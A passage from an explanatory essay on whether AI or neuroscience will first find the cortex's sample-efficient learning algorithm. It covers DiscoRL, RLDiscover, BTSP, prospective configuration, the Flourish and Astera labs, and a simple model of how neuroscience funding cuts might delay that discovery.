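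Oh and colleagues ran the search on 57 Atari games to get a rule called Disco57, then added 46 games from two other collections to get Disco103. Disco57 did well on both of those collections, though neither was used to find it, and both rules did well on three other games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. The team reports that DiscoRL either beat the best existing methods or was competitive with them across these tests. It also improved as they added games and experience to the search.

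Finding Disco103 took 2,048 cores of Google's AI chips running for 60 hours, or about 123,000 core-hours, according to Gaspard (2026) in *GREMLIN*. Each agent ran for 20 million to 200 million steps before a new one replaced it. Disco57 reached its best form after about 34 billion total steps, equivalent to at least 18 years of continuous play. The search condensed that experience into a rule that any later agent can use, much as the genome passes on the results of evolution.

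DiscoRL is not sample-efficient by human standards. In the published Atari tests, each agent trained for 200 million steps. That is at least as much as the 925 hours of play that DeepMind's 2015 program had, while EfficientZero and BBF had two hours. The search rewarded agents for their performance after a great deal of experience, and it found a rule suited to those conditions. A team could instead score agents after two hours.

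Gaspard tested Disco103 with less experience. He gave five agents per game 4 million steps, or about 74 hours of play on Atari, and compared them with DQN:

| Game | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 |
| Q*bert | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 389 |

An algorithm from 2015 won four of the six games, including two that were used in the search. The comparison puts Disco103 at a disadvantage, because Gaspard's agents were small networks that read the console's memory, while the search had used larger ones that took the screen image as input. The scores also varied a lot between agents. Luo's results on other small games were also mixed. Disco103 beat DQN at a version of Catch that never stops and lost to it at a tracking task. When Luo reversed the controls midway through training, Disco103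 seemed to recover faster than DQN, but the advantage disappeared once both stored the same amount of past experience.

A search like DeepMind's moves in small steps, each of which has to raise the agents' reward. It can refine the kind of learner its designers described, but it can't find one that decides for itself what to remember and replay, because the designers didn't let the search change that. If the missing algorithm differs from present ones as much as Byrnes thinks, someone would first have to widen the search in the right direction.

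The search also needs games to train on. Gaspard tried to generate them automatically from random neural networks. A rule trained on 16 of these games outperformed its untrained version on all 26 test games, but DQN still beat it on most of them.

### Language models that rewrite algorithms

A language model can change an algorithm's code, so it is not confined to small numerical steps. In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) had one rewrite three standard RL algorithms, SAC, PPO and DQN. The model first changed one of five parts at a time, such as how the algorithm penalises wrong predictions, and later changed several together. The team trained each new version for 50,000 steps, the promising ones for 200,000, and the five best for a million, using three random starting points for these last runs.

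The search improved the original program in all 26 combinations of algorithm and task, with median gains of 40% for SAC, 84% for PPO and 32% for DQN. Since the old and new programs had the same amount of experience, these are gains in sample efficiency. But most of the original programs were the team's own fairly plain versions. On nine simulated-robot tasks the team also started from strong open-source code, and there the median gain was 2.6%. Three of the nine show how much the starting point matters:

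| Task | Team's own program | After the search | Open-source program | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,094 | 9,054 | 11,002 | 11,065 |
| Ant | 3,733 | 3,786 | 4,075 | 5,189 |
| Walker (running) | 488 | 586 | 753 | 773 |

On four of the nine tasks, the program that the search built from the team's own code scored lower than the open-source program did before any search. Much of the reported gain therefore came from catching up with what engineers had already worked out. The most common improvement, found in 16 of the 17 best SAC programs, was to limit the influence of unusually large errors, which statisticians have done for decades.

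*Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang et al., 2026) puts a coding agent in charge of the optimizer, the part of training that turns errors into changes to the weights. The agent monitors a network as it trains and rewrites the optimizer's code along the way. On image and language tasks without a tuned recipe, it matched or beat the best off-the-shelf optimizer. This is useful to anyone training an unfamiliar kind of network, such as one built around a new learning algorithm. But the agent tailors its code to a single training run, so it does not produce a general rule.

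There is less evidence for broader claims about AI systems doing research. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander estimates how soon AI might get a new paradigm as important as the transformer. The transformer is nine years old, and if we assume that we are at a random point in its period of dominance, the chance that it lasts another x years is 9/(9 + x). That gives a 25% chance of a successor within three years and a 50% chance within nine. Alexander predicts that a successor will come sooner because AI systems will join the research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) examines whether they can do this work using a test called InnovationEval, and the early evidence suggests that they can't yet.

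### Byrnes and the Riemann hypothesis

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes gave two replies to people who expect language models to find the new paradigm. He first said that the models are research tools, like Google or the programming library PyTorch. He also said that he might not care if he was wrong, because most AI safety researchers already study AI systems that do AI research, and he wants to prepare for what happens after the new algorithm arrives. But who finds the algorithm still matters to anyone who hopes to delay it by holding back neuroscience.

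His first reply has aged badly, and so has his example of an answer that money had failed to buy. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Google and PyTorch have never produced anything comparable. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Volunteers had confirmed that the code compiles and proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and that several independently written checkers accept it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one of these checkers finished in under 28 minutes.

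The proof supports Byrnes on one point, because people who badly wanted the answer failed to find it for 167 years. It gives weaker support to his idea that such an answer may look simple in hindsight. Rubinstein's (2026) guide for human readers, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, was already 265 pages long on 22 November and still left thirteen steps unproved. But the Lean proof shrank more than 200-fold in five days, to 76,000 lines in a version posted on 25 November, and may shrink further.

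A learning algorithm is much harder to check than a proof. In RLDiscover, a single final test took between 4 and 10 hours on a GPU, and the result could still be misleading. One program for teaching a robot arm to pick up and place an object scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 from its three random starting points, so its 141-fold average improvement came from one lucky run. Alpöge and Claude also had an exact statement to prove, which researchers looking for a human-like learner don't have.

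But the gap is narrower than this suggests. Lean can check that a step is valid but not that it helps prove the theorem, so Alpöge and Claude had to judge which approaches were promising. That kind of judgement should carry over to research on learning. Byrnes's guess about compute also favors machine search. If the brain's algorithm needs a thousandth of the compute that went into a language model in 2022, a company could train a thousand candidates with the compute used for one such model.

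A search like this could fail if nothing shows that it is getting closer. RLDiscover could discard weak programs after 50,000 steps because better ones usually showed promise early. If an almost-correct version of the cortex's algorithm performs no better than a wrong one, short tests will not distinguish them, and a thousand attempts may be too few. The simulations of cortex theories that Byrnes dismisses as toys could be wrong, or they could be missing only one piece they need to work.

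### Whether AI researchers would need neuroscience

The searches described here changed machine-learning code and scored it on games, without using any measurements from brains. If AI systems do more of the research, this kind of work speeds up most because every experiment runs on a computer, whereas a neuroscientist studying how a synapse changes over a month has to wait a month. That speedup would make it more likely that engineers or their programs find the algorithm before new brain experiments can point to it.

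AI systems could also make better use of existing brain experiments. No person can read the 100,000 papers that Byrnes expects to supply the details, but a large team of AI agents could, and it could turn each competing theory of the cortex into a working program and test it. If one worked, neuroscience would deserve much of the credit, because the design would have come from brain data even though a machine assembled it. However, the measurement needed to decide between the theories may not be in the literature.

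Old recordings are more certain to help in testing a candidate algorithm that already exists. Researchers tested distributional RL this way, using mouse recordings that Uchida's laboratory already had. An AI system with a promising learning rule could search published data for neural activity that matches the rule's predictions, which would help it choose its next training runs.

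## Two laboratories looking for the cortex's algorithm

The measurement that would settle how the cortex learns may not have been made yet. Two well-funded laboratories hope to make it: Flourish, a company in New York, and the Astera Institute, a nonprofit in California. Each employs neuroscientists to study brains and engineers to turn the findings into AI. Their work is the most direct attempt so far to reverse-engineer the cortex's learning algorithm.

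### Flourish

Thomas Reardon created Internet Explorer at Microsoft, later became a neuroscientist, and co-founded CTRL-labs, whose technology lets people control devices with hand gestures. He started Flourish in 2025 with Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), the company raised $500 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with about a fifth of the money coming from Jeff Bezos. The venture firm Lux Capital also invested, but Reardon is a venture partner there, according to Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026), so its investment is weaker evidence of what outsiders think of the science.

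Flourish is betting that the brain's wiring contains a design for much cheaper AI. It plans to study cortical columns, the repeating units of the cortex, in its own laboratory, using electron microscopes that can show single synapses. The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think* reports that the company wants to use connectomics to design AI architectures and does not plan to build new chips.

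Flourish mainly promises to reduce the power that AI uses. It says that a server graphics card uses about 30 times as much power as a human brain, or 600 watts if the brain uses 20, and it hopes to cut this by more than a factor of ten. That would not make a program learn from fewer examples. Two smaller projects are more relevant to sample efficiency: a memory system meant to reduce the data needed for training, and a model that learns continuously on consumer devices. The company reportedly expects a breakthrough by about 2031. It has announced plans but no experimental results or benchmark scores, though as a private company it could have good results that it has not published.

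### Astera

Astera (2025) committed more than $600 million over ten years to a neuroscience programme under Doris Tsao, who is best known for work on how monkeys recognise faces. In 2017 Tsao and Le Chang described each face by 50 numbers that captured its shape and appearance. The firing of each cell in the monkey's face areas roughly tracked one weighted sum of those numbers. About 200 cells gave them about 200 sums for 50 unknowns, so they could work backwards from the firing and draw the face the monkey had seen.

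That result concerns how the brain represents a face, not how it learned to, and Tsao's new hypothesis is also about representation. She proposes that the brain represents the world using elementary units and rules for combining them, much as a language builds sentences from words. Her team plans to record from very large numbers of neurons, infer the units and rules, and then write artificial patterns into the brain. If the theory is right, writing in a new combination should produce a new perception that the theory predicts. This is a stricter test than recording alone, because if the theory is wrong, the result should be a different perception or none.

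In 2025 Astera listed new approaches to AI first among the programme's benefits. The programme's current page, Astera's *Understanding and engineering consciousness*, opens with the question of how matter becomes conscious. It still links the work to AI, saying that principles from the brain could guide world models and that the models could test theories of the brain, but it also covers the self, psychiatric illness and brain implants. Astera promises to share results, data and code there as they come, but the page lists none yet.

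The AI work belongs to a separate programme. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* (2026), Astera's co-founder Jed McCaleb announced more than $1 billion for it over the coming decade, but did not say whether this includes Tsao's $600 million. George, who leads the programme, built the Recursive Cortical Network, the program that read distorted letters. His research lead, Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla, will work on world models that plan at several levels of detail. Astera's *Neuroscience-informed approach to engineering intelligence* lists the group's other questions, including how an agent keeps learning in a changing environment and what the structure of the cortex reveals about learning from little data.

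George's published work gives the best idea of what the group might produce. In 2021 he and colleagues described a program that learns a map even when some places look alike. If two corridors look identical, a program that stores one state per view would merge them. George's program keeps several copies of each view, called *clones*, and learns which one to use from what came before, so "grey corridor after the kitchen" and "grey corridor after the stairs" become different places. It learned the layout of simulated rooms from sequences of views alone and could then plan routes through them. The clones resemble hippocampal cells that fire in the same place but only on one route, and George also links them to the circuits of the cortex. The program is a small demonstration, and it trains with a standard statistical method from the 1970s.

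McCaleb expects brain-inspired AI to be easier to align with human values. Byrnes, who also works at Astera, thinks that depends on which part of the brain people understand first.

### What a wiring diagram can show

Byrnes doubts that a map of an adult cortex, which he compares to the parameters of a trained model, can reveal much about how the animal learned. The curry program from the discussion of forgetting, for example, could reach the weights 1 for chilli and −1 for yoghurt either by alternating between the two dishes or by using elastic weight consolidation. Even a perfect reading of the weights would not reveal which method had produced them.

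The largest published map of a piece of mammalian cortex together with its activity has the same weakness. MICrONS, an IARPA project that began in 2016 and published its main results in 2025, mapped about 500 million synapses in a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex and recorded the activity of some 75,000 neurons there. Ding and colleagues found in these data that neurons with similar responses connect to each other more often than their positions would predict. An ordinary recurrent network that they trained on a simple classification task developed the same pattern. The pattern may be a feature of good networks, but it cannot show that the cortex has a learning rule that engineers lack.

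Buonomano's comparison with ChatGPT supports the same point, though in The Transmitter he does not conclude that such maps are useless. Patel raised much the same objection with Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research, a nonprofit that sets up scientific projects. Marblestone told him that neuroscientists need the kind of description engineers already have of a language model (its architecture, learning rule, starting state, training data and training goal), not an explanation of how a brain recognises the Golden Gate Bridge. Patel answered that engineers know these things because they built the model, not because they read its weights.

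This is a good reply, but a connectome can still rule theories out. Backpropagation needs each connection to receive a signal about how it contributed to an error. If a connectome showed no route for such a signal to reach certain cells, theories that need that route would be wrong. Marblestone sees a connectome as a huge number of such constraints, collected at once instead of through decades of separate experiments. The constraints may be looser than he hopes. Standard electron microscopy shows where cells touch but little about the molecules at each synapse. E11 Bio, one of the projects Marblestone's organisation supports, uses light microscopes and chemical labels to add information about those molecules. Even a labelled map does not directly show the strength of each synapse.

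Maps of brains at different ages could show what changes with experience. But making a map destroys the brain, so nobody can map the same animal before and after it learns something. Researchers can instead compare averages over many cells of the same type in several animals. That may be enough to find a general rule, but it would miss how any one synapse changed.

Gershman objects that researchers will not recognise an algorithm in the brain, even with perfect data, unless they already have the right idea. Nobody can copy every detail of a brain, and he sees no way to choose which details to copy without a computational theory. Tsao has such a theory, which puts her in a stronger position than a laboratory that maps first and interprets later. George has long answered the objection by looking for features of the brain that could exploit a regularity in the world and that also improve a working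 program.

The neuroscientist György Buzsáki takes the opposite view. According to Marblestone, Buzsáki thinks concepts from psychology and AI are made up, and that researchers must start from the brain and invent new ones. Marblestone would fund both approaches but expects borrowed concepts to work better. If he is right, the theory that explains the cortex will probably come from machine learning, and the laboratories will mostly confirm it.

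### A rule measured in the hippocampus

Directly measuring synapses as they change has done better than mapping. The best example is *behavioural-timescale synaptic plasticity* (BTSP), which Katie Bittner, Jeffrey Magee and colleagues described in *Science* in 2017. In traditional accounts, a synapse strengthens when the cells on both sides fire within a few hundredths of a second of each other, usually many times. An animal's experiences last much longer than that. BTSP works over seconds, and one event can be enough.

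Bittner's team studied mice running on a belt with landmarks. A new *place cell*, a hippocampal cell that fires at one particular spot, forms in these steps:

1. As the mouse runs, many input cells fire, each at its own part of the belt. Every synapse that has just been active keeps a fading trace of that activity for a few seconds.
2. The receiving cell produces a *plateau potential*, a long electrical event that can last for a few tenths of a second. Strong combined input usually triggers it, and the researchers could also trigger it with an electrode.
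3. Synapses that were active within a few seconds of the plateau, before or after, grow stronger. They do not need to have helped cause it.
4. On the next lap, those inputs make the cell fire near the same spot, often without another plateau.

The strengthening gets weaker as the gap between the input and the plateau grows, with a time constant of about 1.3 seconds for inputs that came before the plateau and 0.7 seconds for those that came after. An input active one second before gets e^(−1/1.3), or about 46%, of the maximum strengthening, and one active a second after gets about 24%. Because earlier inputs are strengthened more, the cell starts to fire slightly before the mouse reaches the spot, which makes the cell useful for prediction.

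Aaron Milstein and colleagues showed in 2021 that a second plateau elsewhere can move the cell's preferred spot. They explained this with a rule that depends on the synapse's current strength, w:

change in w = G × (w_max − w) − D × w

G and D are how much the event strengthens and weakens the synapse, and both depend on the timing. Close in time to the plateau, G dominates, so weak synapses grow. Further away, D has more influence, so strong synapses shrink. The cell can therefore learn a new place and lose the old one in the same event.

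BTSP passes the design test. Experimenters found that its timing contradicted the rules theorists had been using, and in 2025 Yujie Wu and Wolfgang Maass turned BTSP into a simple program for storing memories. Each synapse is either on or off. For each new item, a small random set of cells has a plateau, and each of their synapses from active inputs switches with a probability of one half. After a single presentation, the network can respond correctly to an incomplete version of the item. Wu and Maass suggest using the method in memory chips that need very little energy and cannot store fine-grained weights.

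That is useful, but it does not yet make machines more sample-efficient. A computer can already save an experience in one step. The Atari programs do so with every frame they play, but they struggle to generalize from what they saved. BTSP explains how an animal stores a place after one visit, but not how it learns from that visit what to expect in a different building.

In a 2025 *Science* paper, William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama measured how single synapses changed in the motor cortex of mice learning to press a lever. Synapses on the branches near the brain's surface strengthened when their neighbours were active at the same time, while those on the branches near the cell body strengthened when the whole cell fired. One neuron therefore follows at least two rules at once, whereas a standard artificial network applies the same rule to all its weights. Nobody knows yet whether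 having more than one rule helps the mouse learn from fewer attempts or is just a biological constraint.

### Settling before learning

Yuhang Song, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues make a more direct claim about sample efficiency in their 2024 theory of *prospective configuration*. In this theory, the network first adjusts its units' activity to fit the correct answer as well as possible, then changes the weights to make that activity more likely next time. Backpropagation instead changes the weights as soon as it has calculated the error.

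Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day its ear is injured, so it smells the fish but hears nothing. It should stop expecting the sound but keep expecting the smell. Suppose seeing the river activates an inner "river" unit through a weight of 1, and that unit predicts the sound and the smell with weights of 1 each. With a step size of 0.2, backpropagation reduces both the sound weight and the weight into the river unit to 0.8, so the predicted smell falls along with the predicted sound.

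With prospective configuration, the river unit's activity h first settles where it best fits all three facts, by minimising

(h − 1)² + (0 − h)² + (1 − h)²

The terms compare h with what the bear sees, hears and smells, and the minimum is at h = ⅔. With a step size of 0.5, the weight into the river unit then falls to 0.83 and the sound weight falls to 0.78. The smell weight rises to 1.11, which almost makes up for the lower weight into the river unit.

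| | Expected sound | Expected smell |
|---|---|---|
| Before the injury | 1 | 1 |
| After one backpropagation step | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| After one step of prospective configuration | 0.65 | 0.93 |

Both methods unlearn the sound by about the same amount, but prospective configuration does less damage to the rest. In Song's simulations, it learned faster than backpropagation under the conditions an animal faces, when examples came one at a time, when there were few of them and when tasks alternated. The theory also reproduced patterns from experiments on human movement and on fear learning in rats.

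The simulations used small networks and simple tasks, and on an ordinary computer the activity takes many rounds of calculation to settle for each example. So the method needs fewer examples but more compute, like model-based RL. In 2025 Francesco Innocenti and colleagues trained networks of a related kind with more than 100 layers, but only on simple image tasks. The evidence from the brain is also indirect. Song's team drew on older models from physics and theories of the visual cortex, in which networks settle into a state of low "energy", and did not derive the rule from recordings of changing synapses. An engineer could have reached it from the mathematics without studying the brain.

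### Innate reward signals

Marblestone suspects that the cortex's algorithm, which both laboratories are looking for, may explain less of human efficiency than people think. In an Asterisk essay, he divides modern AI into architectures, learning rules and training signals, the goals and rewards that determine what a learner gets better at. He thinks engineers have largely mastered the first two but neglected training signals. Machine learning researchers prefer simple goals, such as predicting the next word. He told Patel that evolution may have produced a great deal of specific code to train each part of the brain on its own goals at the right age.

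His argument builds on Byrnes's division of the brain into a *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex, and a mostly innate *steering subsystem*, which includes the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Fear of spiders is an example. An old visual area under the cortex detects something small and dark moving quickly towards the body, and the steering subsystem makes the person flinch. Other circuits then learn to predict the flinch from whatever the cortex is representing. Since the cortex has a concept of spiders, the word "spider" can come to trigger the same alarm. The genes need to specify only a crude detector, because the link to the concept of spiders is learned.

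Such signals could greatly reduce the data needed for learning. Marblestone cites a 2012 model by Shimon Ullman and colleagues in which an infant starts with a simple detector for one thing making another move. The thing causing the motion is usually a hand, so the detector supplies labels for learning to recognise hands. People tend to look at what their hands are doing, so hands then supply labels for learning where someone is looking. A network without the first detector would need either pictures labelled by a person or far more video.

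Some biological evidence supports the idea of a complicated innate teacher. A 2023 study found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where such a teacher would need them. The fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send signals to different parts of its learning centre, whereas a typical RL program has one reward. EMPA's results are also consistent with the idea, since the program failed at long games without its directed exploration of untested objects.

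Marblestone calls the idea a hunch and raises one of the best objections to it himself. Language models learned to talk without eye contact, embarrassment or any interest in other people. They needed trillions of words, so the objection doesn't settle the question of efficiency, but it shows that a learner can do without human rewards when data are plentiful. Byrnes expects that a system needs far fewer innate drives to become intelligent than to care about others as people do. He wants researchers to study the steering subsystem first because its circuits may explain compassion. He thinks connectomes would help more there than in the cortex, since these circuits are innate and each does a particular job.

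If Marblestone is right, Flourish is imaging the wrong part of the brain, though Astera's plan does include how the self acquires its motivations. Engineers would not have to wait for either laboratory. In DeepMind's search for learning rules, the rule already determines what an agent should predict, and a similar search could test innate rewards and keep those that make agents learn quickly. Because engineers can run these experiments deliberately, they might not need the hundreds of millions of years that evolution took.

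### How close the laboratories are

Neither laboratory has announced a program that learns from less data than the best ordinary methods. Flourish has given itself until about 2031. MICrONS took nine years from launch to its main results on one cubic millimetre, though better software should now make the work quicker. Tsao and George have funding into the mid-2030s. Marblestone, who would like connectomics to matter, thinks it will have little effect if transformative AI arrives within a couple of years, but said his own estimate was about ten years. Rivals are moving faster. Flapping Airplanes raised $1 billion in October 2026 to train AI with less data and compute (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*).

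Astera's AI group is probably closer to finding the algorithm than Flourish, because George and Lázaro-Gredilla already have programs that work on small problems and don't need to wait for Tsao's recordings. An early success would therefore probably come more from their existing theories than from the new measurements. The group tests itself on tasks that people still do much better than AI, but these are becoming scarcer. ARC-AGI-3 was one in March 2026, and by the autumn a language model had beaten the typical person at it. Learning a new Atari game from scratch from two hours of play, as BBF did, would be a fairer test of a new algorithm, since the program could not rely on knowledge from the internet.

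## What cutting neuroscience funding could delay

Flourish and Astera run on private money, but governments pay for most basic research on the brain. A government could speed up or slow down the search for the cortex's algorithm by changing what it spends. Zador and colleagues want governments to spend much more. Byrnes hopes the search will take longer, and some others who worry about AI would prefer that certain kinds of brain research not happen. How long spending cuts could delay the discovery depends mostly on who else is looking for the algorithm.

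### What the critics want to slow down

In 2023, Byrnes considered what would follow if researchers worked out the cortex's algorithm later. He was writing for people who can choose which fields to speed up, such as donors and scientists, and did not ask for smaller budgets. AI safety researchers would have more time, which he thinks is very important. He concedes that AGI would then be more likely to come from some other research programme, but this does not sway him much either way. Other changes in the meantime, such as cheaper chips and better or worse relations between countries, do not sway him much either.

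His concession limits how much time safety researchers would gain. If neuroscientists would find the algorithm in 2033 and engineers would find an equivalent one in 2034, delaying neuroscience by ten years would gain them only one year.

Byrnes would value even that year. In *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, 0 to 30 person-years of research will take it far past human ability in nearly every field. Ten people could do 30 person-years of work in three years. With so little time after the discovery, safety researchers would have to do most of their work before it.

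He also wants some brain research to go faster. He complains that nearly all neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms study how the brain learns from reward signals, while few study how the hypothalamus and brainstem calculate those signals. An even cut across neuroscience would slow this neglected research as well as the work he fears.

Other critics object to the goal of *whole brain emulation*, which means running a copy of a person's brain on a computer accurately enough that it thinks and keeps learning as the person would. Such a copy might be a fairly safe kind of powerful AI, because it would start with human values. But the critics argue that some parts of the brain are much easier to measure and model than others, so for years a project would have only pieces, such as an accurate model of how one type of neuron changes as it learns. AI companies could use those pieces immediately,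 without the rest of the brain, including whatever makes people care about one another.

A project could try to keep its results secret, but its staff would eventually leave and take their knowledge with them. Even the news that a method works would help competitors. The project could also fill gaps in its measurements by training the copy until it performs well, but this would make the copy more capable without making it more human.

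The same critics think ordinary neuroscience is fairly unlikely to produce dangerous algorithms soon, because the brain is hard to study and most neuroscientists are not trying to build a working copy. If they are right, a general budget cut would mostly stop harmless research. Byrnes is more hopeful about brain mapping than the critics are about emulation. He thinks that if researchers had already mapped a human brain by the time they understood how it learns, emulation might arrive at nearly the same time as other brain-like AI. In the best case, a very secretive project could then have a few years' lead.

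### Public money

The best-known American programme for studying the brain is the BRAIN Initiative, which ten institutes and centres of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) have run together since it began in 2013. Its money comes partly from the institutes' regular yearly budgets, called the base, and partly from the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that set a different amount for each year up to fiscal year 2026, which ended in September. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* gives the totals up to 2025, and the Society for Neuroscience (SfN, 2026) gives the total for 2026.

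| Fiscal year | Base | Cures Act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $468 million | $152 million | $620 million |
| 2023 | $230 million | $450 million | $680 million |
| 2024 | $230 million | $172 million | $402 million |
| 2025 | $230 million | $91 million | $321 million |
| 2026 | $234 million | $195 million | $429 million |
| 2027, if the base stays the same | $234 million | $0 | $234 million |

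In 2023 Congress halved the programme's base funding because its Cures Act money was about to rise sharply. When that money later fell on schedule, Congress kept the base at the lower level, and the programme lost 53% of its budget in two years. The cut resulted from an old spending schedule, not concern about AI.

The schedule has now run out. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that 150 organisations asked for $468 million for 2027, slightly more than the amount lost. The House committee's bill includes no Cures Act money for 2027 but gives the neurology institute $62 million more, according to a summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats, *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education, and Related Agencies*. Even if all of that increase went to the BRAIN Initiative, it would cover less than a third of the loss.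 The Senate has proposed $500 million more for NIH as a whole, according to AIBS's *Latest Public Policy Report* (2026). A stopgap law keeps the agencies running until 11 December, and Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes the final amounts as unsettled.

The totals may overstate how much new research the programme can start, because NIH now pays for some grants several years in advance. If a five-year project costs $200,000 a year, $10 million can start 50 projects when NIH pays one year at a time, but only ten when it pays for all five years at once.

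Only part of the money goes to research on learning, and NIH's published totals don't show how much because they are broken down by source, not topic. The programme's stated priorities are an atlas of the brain's cell types, maps of its connections, tools for reaching particular kinds of cell, and a project on how the brain controls behaviour. Any of these could help research on learning, but none is mainly about it. If a fifth of the budget went to learning, which is only a guess, that would have been $86 million in 2026.

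The BRAIN Initiative is also a small part of American government spending on the brain. *Analysis of the FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026), by COSSA, an association of social science organisations, lists 2026 budgets of $2.80 billion for the neurology institute and $2.19 billion for the mental health institute. Together they have nearly 12 times as much money as the BRAIN Initiative. Much of it pays for research on conditions such as stroke, epilepsy and depression, but it also supports many of the laboratories that study synapses. The president asked Congress to cut NIH's total budget by 11% for 2027, from $47.2 billion to $42.0 billion, and the House committee refused.

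### Private money

Several new machine-learning companies are looking for better learning algorithms without studying brains in a laboratory. Yann LeCun, whose network read zip codes in 1989, co-founded AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion to build world models. Ineffable Intelligence has raised $1.1 billion. Its founder, David Silver, led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and wants AI to learn more from its own experience than from human text. Flapping Airplanes started with $180 million and raised another $1 billion in October. One of its founders calls the brain an "existence proof", as Byrnes does. The company takes brains as evidence that learning from much less data is possible, but not as a guide to how to do it, so it belongs on the machine-learning route.

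The table compares these sums with what the brain-first laboratories have. It assumes that Flourish's money lasts until about 2031 and that the three machine-learning companies spend theirs over three years.

| Funder | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| BRAIN Initiative, 2026 | $429 million | $429 million |
| Flourish | $500 million | $100 million |
| Astera, neuroscience | $600 million over ten years | $60 million |
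| Astera, AI | $1 billion over ten years | $100 million |
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | $340 million |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | $370 million |
| Flapping Airplanes | $1.18 billion | $390 million |

The three machine-learning companies have raised $3.3 billion, while the BRAIN Initiative received $1.8 billion from 2023 through 2026. On these assumptions, Flourish and Astera together spend up to about $260 million a year, or $200 million if Astera's $1 billion already includes the $600 million for neuroscience. If Congress keeps the BRAIN Initiative's base funding unchanged, private brain-first spending could match the initiative's whole budget in 2027 and would target the cortex's algorithm much more directly.

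Spending is a poor guide to the chance of success, because chips at AMI Labs and an electron microscope serve very different purposes, and large sums can go into an approach that doesn't work. But the comparison does show that a government could halve its neuroscience funding without affecting most of the money spent on this search.

### A simple model of the delay

To estimate the delay, suppose that each year there is some chance that neuroscience will produce the algorithm, and some chance that any other route will, including AI systems that search for it. Call these yearly rates a and b. If they stay constant and the routes are independent, the rates add up, and the average wait is

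expected wait = 1/(a + b)

With a die, for example, a six comes up on one roll in six, so getting a six takes six rolls on average, and getting either a five or a six takes three. With a = 0.02 and b = 0.08, the average wait is 1/0.10, or 10 years, which is within Byrnes's guess of 5 to 25 years until AGI. Neuroscience would find the algorithm first 20% of the time, because it contributes 0.02 of the total rate of 0.10.

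Suppose a government's funding cut halved a, the rate at which neuroscience would find the algorithm. The average wait would rise from 10 years to 1/0.09, or 11.1 years. The extra 1.1 years is an average over very unequal cases. We can think of the cut as cancelling half of the discoveries that neuroscience would have made. In 80% of cases, another route gets there first and the cut changes nothing. In 10%, neuroscience gets there first and its discovery survives. In the remaining 10%, the cut cancels the discovery and the world waits another 11.1 years on average, which adds 1.1 years to the overall average.

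Governments control only part of neuroscience, though. If public money accounts for half of a, and a government withholds half of that money, a falls by a quarter, to 0.015. The wait is then 10.5 years, a delay of about six months. Someone who believes that researchers will probably find the algorithm by studying the cortex would swap the two rates and estimate a much longer delay.

| Change to neuroscience | Wait if a = 0.02 and b = 0.08 | Wait if a = 0.08 and b = 0.02 |
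|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 10 years |
| Its rate falls by a quarter | 10.5 years | 12.5 years |
| Its rate falls by half | 11.1 years | 16.7 years |
| It stops completely | 12.5 years | 50 years |

People who disagree about restraint mostly disagree about which column is closer to the truth. In the first column, even a worldwide ban on neuroscience would delay the algorithm by only two and a half years.

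The model also gives a rough estimate of how much the BRAIN Initiative's present troubles might delay the algorithm. If Congress does not replace the Cures Act money, the programme will lose 45% of its 2026 budget. If the programme supplies a quarter of the public contribution to a, which is another guess, that loss would lower a by about 6% and delay the algorithm by six weeks in the first column and six months in the second.

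Zador and colleagues could use the same formula to argue for more spending. Doubling a from 0.02 to 0.04 would shorten the wait from 10 years to 8.3. Neuroscience is therefore worth funding for those who want the algorithm soon, even if machine learning is more likely to produce it.

Halving the budgets of the neurology and mental health institutes would remove about $2.5 billion a year, or $25 billion over a decade, and on the first column's numbers it would delay the algorithm by about six months. Patients would bear much of the harm. Jennifer French, who chairs the board of the American Brain Coalition, which organised the letter to Congress, told The Transmitter that without investment today there will be no treatments tomorrow. A government could reduce the harm by cutting only research on how the cortex learns, but officials would have to recognise that research in advance. Wolfram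 Schultz, for example, recorded from dopamine cells for years before anyone connected them with a learning algorithm.

### Where the model could be wrong

The rate of discovery may not depend much on money. Byrnes points out in *Foom & Doom 1* that researchers have failed to work out the cortex's algorithm despite decades of work and billions of dollars. A smaller budget might hardly matter if they lack an idea rather than data, as Gershman suspects. If doubling funding raised the rate of discovery by only 40%, halving all neuroscience funding would lower the rate by about 30% and cause a delay of 0.6 years instead of 1.1. The effect could also be larger than the model assumes, because a brain map that loses half its funding may never be finished, and a half-finished map could be worth much less than half as much as a complete one.

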